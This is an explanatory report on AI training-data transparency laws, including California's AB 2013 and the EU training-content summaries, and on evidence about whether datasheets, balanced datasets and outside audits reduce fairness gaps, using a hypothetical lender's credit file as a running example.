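AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians. They must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected and first used them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data.

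Developers in California must also state whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. The EU form has no equally direct question about either, but it has fields for crawler names and domains, which California's list lacks. Neither law requires a list of individual works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok was trained on one of their drawings. A summary may give the illustrator a dataset and a collection period to check, but nothing more specific.

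The first filings under California's statute stayed "high-level". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave general descriptions without details about particular datasets.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, according to PPC Land (2026). The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge did not find the law constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Until it rules otherwise, xAI has to comply.

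### Other laws that affect the lender

If the lender operates in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires some of this work. The lender generally has to keep a record of why it processes personal data, whose data it holds, who receives it and when it plans to delete the data. When it buys applications from a broker, it usually has to tell the applicants where it got their data. The lender therefore has a legal reason to record where the data in its credit file came from a year before the AI Act gives it one.

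US federal credit rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants their race unless the loan is a mortgage. A lender may therefore lack the group labels it needs to check whether its data is representative, and have to estimate them, which introduces the errors described earlier.

### Management standards and certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to run its AI work. Its data controls cover how the organisation acquires, selects and prepares data, what quality it requires, and how it records provenance. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Outside auditors can then certify the system.

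A certificate shows that auditors found a working management system within a stated scope, not that any particular dataset is accurate or representative. Auditors look at a sample of records, and the scope may leave out some of the organisation's products. The lender could hold a valid certificate while 12% of group C's repayment labels were wrong, as long as it had and followed a process for finding such errors. A customer shown a certificate should ask for its scope and the list of controls the organisation left out.

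The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary. It groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Among other things, organisations that follow it document how they collected and selected data and whether the data is representative and suitable. They also evaluate fairness and prepare ways to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. NIST does not certify anyone, so when a company says it is "aligned with the NIST framework", that is its own description.

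### What four developers disclosed

The EU form lets readers compare developers' answers field by field. The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, from SpacexAI (formerly xAI). Google's text band comes from Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the summaries.

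| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None named | None named |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to a list | "xAI Web Crawler" |
| Crawling period | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a cut-off of January 2025 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
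| Main domains crawled | Types of site | Types of site, and endings such as .com | Sectors, such as education | Types of site, and X |
| Sources of user data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions, user feedback, and staff use of internal models | Products such as Gemini Apps | Grok |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and others not named | Types of model only | The Gemini 3 family, and others not named | Grok 4.3, and others not named |

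Developers did disclose some specific facts on the form. Anthropic said that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts". xAI listed posts from X and anonymised records of how people work in Cursor, a programming tool. OpenAI named three of the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, so if one of them is found to have a fault, outsiders will know that GPT-6 Astra might have it too.

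Other answers are unclear. OpenAI says its crawling period began in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so someone else presumably crawled the oldest material. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" and described "broad partnerships". On that question, the versions of the form that Google and xAI filled in have only "Yes" and "No".

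OpenAI and xAI also use an identical sentence to describe the languages in their data, citing strong English coverage and substantial representation of the EU's official languages. A Maltese bank choosing a chatbot for its customers could not tell from this whether either model was trained on much Maltese. Anthropic does give examples of languages with less data, including Basque, Breton and Korean.

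A newspaper that wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on its articles could search its server logs for visits from GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler. Finding none wouldn't rule out training, because OpenAI also used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by others. Common Crawl is released in dated versions, and the newspaper could search for its articles in the versions OpenAI used, but OpenAI's summary doesn't specify them.

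Apart from language, these summaries contain almost no information about who is represented in the data. They have no figures for age, sex or ethnicity, no list of known errors, and no explanation of what the developer would do about a bad dataset. The form deals mostly with provenance because its main purpose is to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

### How well developers comply with the EU rule

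In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the Commission's form into 242 checks. They graded each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish summaries began, a review found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found only four documents labelled as summaries, all from smaller developers or open projects, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The best summary, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%. In the field on whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all laws on personal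 information.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found very brief descriptions of training data in the documents that accompanied GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that large developers were exploiting the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

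Their later behaviour fits that explanation. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the first version of its summary is dated 2 July 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. Summaries for more recent models have been on time. OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra summary a day before the launch, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) came six days before launch.

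The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued to count public summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August. By December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one.

The grades have risen less than the number of summaries. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 15 received an A or B for transparency, and most of those came from small or publicly funded projects. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI received a C or C+ for transparency, and all those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness.

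The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores Anthropic's section on public datasets at 18% for completeness because the only dataset named there was Common Crawl. The lab also objects to hedged wording across the industry. For example, Microsoft states that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used the method for a particular model.

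The researchers chose how much each check counts towards these grades, and they treat the form's optional fields as mandatory, so a company can fill in everything the law requires and still lose marks. One person scored each of the first five summaries and another verified the scores, which is less reliable than two people scoring independently. Some developers can also get high marks more easily than others. Bria AI received a B+ and an A, but it trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the form requires little information. None of the checks compares a summary with the training data, so a convincing false summary could get the same grade as an accurate one.

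The number of missing summaries is uncertain too. The lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as having none, but Google names that model in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. One summary may legally cover several models, but the lab objects that Google's models differ too much to share one.

According to the lab, the AI Office is now investigating whether developers comply. If it accepts categories of website instead of domain names, the current summaries will probably become the norm. The Office is unlikely to compare the summaries with the training data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission does not plan content-level audits, although it can act on complaints and alerts from its scientific panel.

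### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than training data. Its researchers award a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition, which appears to be the latest.

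| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents, which companies could then dispute | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted, including new disclosures | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports, or for six companies the researchers' own search | 40 |

The method changed each time, so the sharp rise and later fall in these averages aren't reliable evidence that companies improved and then got worse. In 2024, companies could earn points by disclosing something new in their reports. They did so on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise from 37 to 58.

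In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Four of these companies (xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba) scored between 14 and roughly 30. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49 instead of 40.7, so they account for around half of the fall since 2024.

The other half could come from new indicators, the departure of some 2024 companies or companies disclosing less. At least one company did disclose less, as AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost only 2, so new indicators alone seem unlikely to explain the larger drops. A company's rank within one year is therefore better evidence than the change in the average.

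Twenty of the 2025 indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how companies acquired it, including the five largest sources of each kind, what they paid for licensed data, and the instructions they gave to the people who produced or labelled data. Three cover processing, and five cover the data's properties, such as its size, its languages and whether outsiders can access it. Training data, computing power and the effects of the models in use were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

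The Index and the EU rule can give opposite impressions of the same company. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the Index's history, and Writer was also among the top three, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for several recent models from either company. xAI scored 14 and received no point for the name of its crawler, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, but it published an EU summary before launching Grok 4.5. IBM may have published similar information elsewhere, so a missing summary doesn't necessarily mean a company is secretive.

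Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher on the Index than those that didn't. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, so signing is weak evidence that a company is open about its training data.

### Why developers withhold details

Trade secrecy is the reason developers give most openly for not disclosing their training data. In its lawsuit, xAI argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A competitor that knew which sources xAI had chosen, and in what proportions, could copy its work without paying for the experiments behind it.

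CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it got from other people. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief to the appeals court that governments should have wide freedom to pass laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. One of its legal fellows said in a press comment that companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups has also asked the court to uphold the law, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

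The trade-secret argument is much stronger for some details than for others. A company probably gains an advantage from its exact mixture of sources and its filtering methods, but not from the version of Common Crawl it used, because anyone can download every version. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may choose a supplier partly for its openness, while a consumer chatbot company gains less from openness.

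Litigation gives developers another reason to be vague. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a company that named a disputed source would give the next claimant evidence. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of the sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries. This caution is rational for a company, but it defeats the purpose of the EU rule, which is to help rights holders find out whether they have a claim.

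Even when a developer's summary of its training data is vague, rights holders can sometimes support a claim by showing that the model reproduces their work. In November 2025 a German court ruled against OpenAI because its model had reproduced memorised song lyrics, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Rights holders depend much more on disclosure when their work influenced a model but doesn't appear in its answers.

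Some secrecy also protects people, as it did when LAION kept its list of links to suspected abuse images private. A complete list of the websites a developer regularly crawls could help an attacker decide where to plant false or malicious text. This risk is a reason to withhold some entries or publish them late, but it hardly justifies leaving out every domain name.

Confidential access could settle part of the dispute. The AI Office can already request a developer's technical documentation, and once the high-risk duties apply, national authorities will be able to demand full access to training datasets. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to explain the source, scale, type and labelling rules of their training data when regulators inspect them. An outside auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could also examine the data and publish a conclusion without releasing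 the data.

Regulators and auditors can check things that a public summary can't prove, such as whether a developer excluded sites that had opted out. But this helps only if they have enough staff and are willing to check, and it doesn't help an illustrator who wants to know whether one drawing was in the training data. Developers could answer that kind of question without publishing everything, for instance by letting a website's verified owner ask whether its pages were used.

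Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a fuller list of contents would leave out the practices, standards and reasoning that shaped a dataset. The lender's summary could accurately state that the credit model was trained on 10,000 loan applications from 2019 to 2023, but it would not show that loan officers had refused 40% of group C's applicants, or that someone had decided to treat the blanks as defaults.

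## Whether these practices make AI fairer and organisations more accountable

Small experiments suggest that datasheets help engineers notice faults in a dataset, but researchers have rarely measured whether engineers then make different decisions, or whether those decisions help the people the AI system affects. There is better evidence that adding data on an under-represented group can narrow a fairness gap, although sometimes it makes no difference. In one well-known case, three companies reduced large gaps after outsiders published them.

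*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 studies of how people use them. It identifies four ways records could help: informing later users, helping teams work together, prompting ethical reflection, and improving development and oversight in general. According to the review, there is limited evidence that records lead to better governance.

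Researchers have mostly studied these practices by asking practitioners about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments. Studies since 2023 describe documentation as more routine, and some practitioners now have it in their performance targets. This shows progress in writing records, but interviews can't show whether the records changed any outcomes.

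### What engineers notice with a datasheet

Boyd ran an experiment on datasheets, reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) and in a 2021 paper. The 23 participants, who were machine learning practitioners and students, each had about 25 minutes to plan a face recognition system for a jewellery chain that wanted to identify repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". They received a sample of 171 photographs, of which about 71% seemed to show men and 89% white people. Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well.

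Participants thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| Only in the interview | 3 | 8 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The participant who never raised an issue was also the only one who didn't open the datasheet. With groups this small, the difference between 7 of 11 and 4 of 12 could easily be luck. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 22% of the time. More persuasive evidence is that four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first issue.

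Managers may get some of the benefit of datasheets with less effort by asking engineers whether they noticed any ethical problems. In Boyd's interviews, all 12 participants without a datasheet had raised an issue by the end, five of them only when Boyd asked directly.

Boyd tested an unusually candid datasheet, which disclosed that the data came mostly from white men and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to their use. The one-line answers that Heger and colleagues collected from practitioners would give a reader much less to notice. Boyd's sessions also took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been thinking about race and policing more than usual.

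Participants who noticed a problem disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted the photographs to match the criminal population, which would risk building past policing into the data. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, though one later rejected the idea. Four participants, all of whom had datasheets, considered replacing the dataset, but one without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project. Nobody built a model, so the experiment can't show which plans would have reduced a fairness gap.

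### Whether other readers understand the records

Ten of Boyd's 11 participants opened the datasheet without encouragement, but they were engineers in a study. A compliance officer or product manager may struggle more with a datasheet. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), researchers interviewed people as they explored an ordinary model card and then an interactive one. Winecoff and Bogen report that in a study of this kind, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners could not tell the model's basic purpose from its documentation.

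A structured layout seems to make documentation easier to use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites evaluations in which people found information faster and did better work with it when they had a structured card instead of a narrative document. The software used to write documentation matters too, since Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which practitioners made more errors and recorded fewer ethical concerns when they had to work outside their usual tools.

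Members of the public may not notice bias when they are shown training data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) describes three online experiments in which 769 people looked at a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. In one version, nearly all the happy training photographs showed white people and nearly all the sad ones showed Black people. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias until they saw the system make more mistakes on Black faces. Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, mainly when the sad photographs showed Black people. A datasheet with a written warning might have worked better than photographs, but the experiments did not test one.

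A reassuring statement about data can also raise trust in a system without showing that the system is fair. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that participants expected a system to be fairer, and trusted it more, when they saw signs of racial diversity in its training data or among the people who labelled it. If the hypothetical lender advertised a balanced loan file, customers might assume its model treated every group equally well.

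Even a careful reader can miss a fault in part of a dataset if the documentation reports only an average for the whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises the documentation of XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of extreme speech from several countries. But the labels in its Kenyan portion had a kappa of only 0.13, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A developer building a safety filter for Kenya could read all the documentation and still not know that the relevant labels were unreliable. To prevent this, dataset creators should report label quality separately for each language, just as the lender should for each group.

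### Whether records change decisions

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a field experiment on whether documentation affects decisions, though it tested documentation for models rather than datasets. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models. For the other 26 they rose by about 2%, no more than in the comparison group, possibly because the trial overlapped with Thanksgiving.

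Downloads are a poor measure of responsible choice, because a good card should lead some people not to use a model. There is even less evidence for dataset cards. Yang and colleagues used a model to predict how a usage section affects a dataset's downloads, and left a randomised trial for future research.

Staff who notice a problem may also lack the power to fix it. Winecoff and Bogen cite an ethnographic study of data labelling in which practitioners recognised that identity is complex, but the organisation still defined race by fixed, mutually exclusive categories, and business demands determined what went into the records.

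None of these experiments measured a finished model's error rates for each group, decisions about real applicants, or whether anyone got a wrong decision reversed. A large company could measure some of this by requiring datasheets from a randomly chosen half of its teams, then comparing the fairness gaps in the two halves' models a year later. It would have to test every model the same way. Otherwise, teams with datasheets might appear to have more problems only because they looked for them.

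### When more data narrows a fairness gap

Checking that a dataset is representative leads to fairer treatment only if better data produces a better model. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* by training models to detect 14 chest diseases in X-rays. They varied the share of images from women between 0% and 100%, but kept the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same.

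Models trained on X-rays from only one gender did worse on the other. When one gender supplied 25% of the training images, performance for that gender was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well for each gender as one trained only on that gender. The difference between single-gender models also appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other model designs.

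This doesn't mean that more data will close every gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts, each with a different remedy:

| Part of the error | What causes it | What reduces it | Example for the lender's group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | The model depends too much on which records happened to be in the sample | More records | C has only 500 records |
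| Bias, in the statistical sense | The model is too simple to capture the group's pattern | A more flexible model | Seasonal income predicts repayment differently in C |
| Noise | The recorded information doesn't settle the outcome | New kinds of information | The file omits rent payments, which would predict repayment in C |

The fairness gap is the sum of the groups' differences in these three parts. If C's extra error is mostly variance, the lender should collect more C records. If it is mostly noise, thousands more records with the same columns will barely help.

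Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use a formula that makes this concrete. The expected error for a group is approximately:

σ² ÷ (records from the group)^p + τ² ÷ (all records)^q + δ

The first term shrinks as the group's own records increase, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, because data from one group can help the model learn about others. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however many records are added. Of the three parts above, extra data reduces variance, while noise and statistical bias mostly remain in δ.

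Suppose that for the lender p and q are both ½, and that σ² and τ² are both 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the floor matters. With a floor of 8%, group C's 500 records in a file of 10,000 give it an error rate of about 13.5% (4.5 + 1 + 8), while A's 7,800 records give it 10.1%. The table compares the lender's file with the two alternatives from the section on representativeness:

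| File of 10,000 records | Records from A | Records from C | Gap if both floors are 8% | Gap if C's floor is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's file | 7,800 | 500 | 3.3 points | 7.3 points |
| A miniature of the applicants | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Equal groups | 3,333 | 3,333 | None | 4.0 points |

Equal groups eliminate the gap when the floors match, but more than half of the original gap remains when C's floor is higher. The equal file also raises A's error rate from 10.1% to 10.7%, because the lender has replaced some of A's records.

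The formula also implies that, if groups differ only in size, the file that gives the lowest error across all applicants should over-represent the small groups. An extra record from C improves the model more than an extra record from A, because the file already has thousands from A. With the numbers above, each group's best share is proportional to its share of applicants raised to the power of two-thirds. A, B and C make up 60%, 25% and 15% of applicants, so the best file would be about 51% A, 29% B and 20% C. Up to that point, the lender can improve accuracy for C without reducing overall accuracy.

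Rolf and colleagues report that giving extra weight to under-represented groups can help, but that the dataset's make-up affected performance more consistently. Their formula assumes that labels are meaningful for every group, so it would not apply if loan officers had recorded C's repayments wrongly.

### When balance makes little difference

Later experiments found that a dataset's composition hardly mattered for some groups. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that detect a lung condition in X-rays, find skin lesions in photographs or flag toxic comments in text. They fine-tuned each model on 11 datasets of the same size, in which a chosen group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

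The results varied widely. The X-ray model performed equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data contained none from that source.

The usual warning signs, rarity in the original data and poor performance by the original model, did not predict which groups would benefit from extra records. Some groups with at least one of these signs gained almost nothing. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but adding more images of them did not improve the model's results for them.

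Alloula and colleagues propose that what matters is how differently the model represents the groups internally. A model turns each record into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before making a prediction. If these lists are similar for two groups, the model can apply what it learns from one to the other. They support this with a mathematical result for fine-tuning that changes only a model's last layer. Suppose that, among people with the same true outcome, the two groups' representations are at most two percentage points apart in total variation distance, the measure used earlier to compare group shares. Then accuracy for those people can differ by at most two points between the groups, whatever last layer is chosen.

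The lender could use this before paying for more data. If the model represents C's applications much like everyone else's, extra C records will probably do little, and the lender should look for wrong labels or missing information instead. If C's applications form a separate cluster, extra records are more likely to help. The lender would still need C records to test the model.

These findings seem to contradict the earlier X-ray study. Alloula and colleagues also cite work in which adding images of women left a model's performance on women unchanged or lowered it. The models' earlier training may partly explain the difference. Larrazabal and colleagues began with a model trained on everyday photographs, so the training of their men-only models included no X-rays of women. Alloula and colleagues began with models already trained on a random sample of the same medical data, which included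 both groups. Balance may therefore matter more in the original training than in later fine-tuning. A company adapting another developer's language model would usually be fine-tuning it, so balancing its own data may make little difference.

Balancing one characteristic can also leave related ones unbalanced. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) examined models that recognise objects and activities in photographs of people. Even when every label appeared equally often with men and women, the models' predictions linked labels with gender more strongly than the data did. In a set of cooking photographs with equal numbers of men and women, one gender may still appear with children more often, and a model can learn from that difference.

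### What happened after Gender Shades

The best-known case of a shrinking fairness gap began with Buolamwini and Gebru's test of three companies' gender classifiers, mentioned in the first section and published as *Gender Shades* (2018). They used 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the original audit had not named:

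| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Rolf and colleagues write that companies responded to the audit by collecting more data on the groups their systems had failed, which often improved overall accuracy too. This is consistent with a gap caused mainly by too little data.

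Publicity seems a likely cause of at least part of the improvement, though the study's design can't prove it. The named companies improved quickly, while Amazon and Kairos, which hadn't been named, had error rates close to where the named companies had started. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so they may also have been improving. Face analysis was getting better in general, and developers who knew about the benchmark could have tuned their systems to it.

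Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' internal records, which suggests that outside testing can hold companies accountable faster than documentation can when the harm is a measurable error. Testing the lender this way would be harder, because an outsider can't submit thousands of realistic loan applications or see who later repaid.

Narrowing the accuracy gap between groups also didn't settle whether the product should exist. Microsoft withdrew gender classification from its face analysis service in 2022, although its classifier had become accurate for all four groups in the audit. Better accuracy doesn't address the objection that a company shouldn't guess people's gender from their faces.

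### The case against paperwork

Critics worry that documentation can replace the improvement it was meant to bring about. Deng and colleagues found this concern in recent studies, in which practitioners feared that documentation would become a compliance exercise. In fields with existing anti-discrimination rules, such as finance and hiring, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it.

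*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) uses the term "transparency theater" for detailed records that nobody verifies or updates, or that have no connection to the training run. It proposes tying each statement to a logged event, such as the removal of patients' names, so that outdated statements are easier to detect. This would help check facts about processing, but it wouldn't expose a false statement of purpose, because a log can't record why a company really built something.

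Records can also shift responsibility to the reader. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as a statement that a model is not a clinical diagnostic tool, in about 89% of the limitations sections written for the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. These disclaimers are useful warnings, but a developer can also point to them after a harm it could have foreseen. Winecoff and Bogen report that some practitioners feared listing ethical concerns would give users a false sense of security.

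The most serious objection is that good records can make a harmful system look legitimate. Boyd's jewellery chain could document every photograph, balance its data perfectly and still follow innocent customers around its shops because a model flagged them as suspicious. A team can honestly answer a datasheet's questions about whether data suits a purpose without considering whether the purpose is acceptable.

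Defenders of documentation reply that people can't investigate or correct a wrong without records. An outside test of the lender's model can't show whether the lender knew about a fairness gap, who decided to keep using the model, or which applicants deserve a new decision. Winecoff and Bogen argue that audits of an organisation's procedures also need records, because an auditor can't learn about the procedures by analysing the system itself. They add that staff who try to reconstruct this information later often get it wrong.

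Both sides have a good case because they are talking about different effects. Keeping a record doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, but without one, a refused applicant may never be able to prove what happened.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

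The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 20% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply. It also doesn't require dataset documentation, so candidates may learn that a gap exists but not what caused it.

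Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the other 95% did not necessarily break it. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Job applicants can't tell which, and neither could the researchers, who called the situation "null compliance" because a missing report doesn't show whether an employer has complied.

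Enforcement has been weak as well. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the responsible city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The New York law largely lets employers decide whether anyone examines them, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and published the results themselves. A stronger law could require every large employer to list its hiring tools and explain any exemption it claims, which would give the city a reason to investigate employers that don't report.
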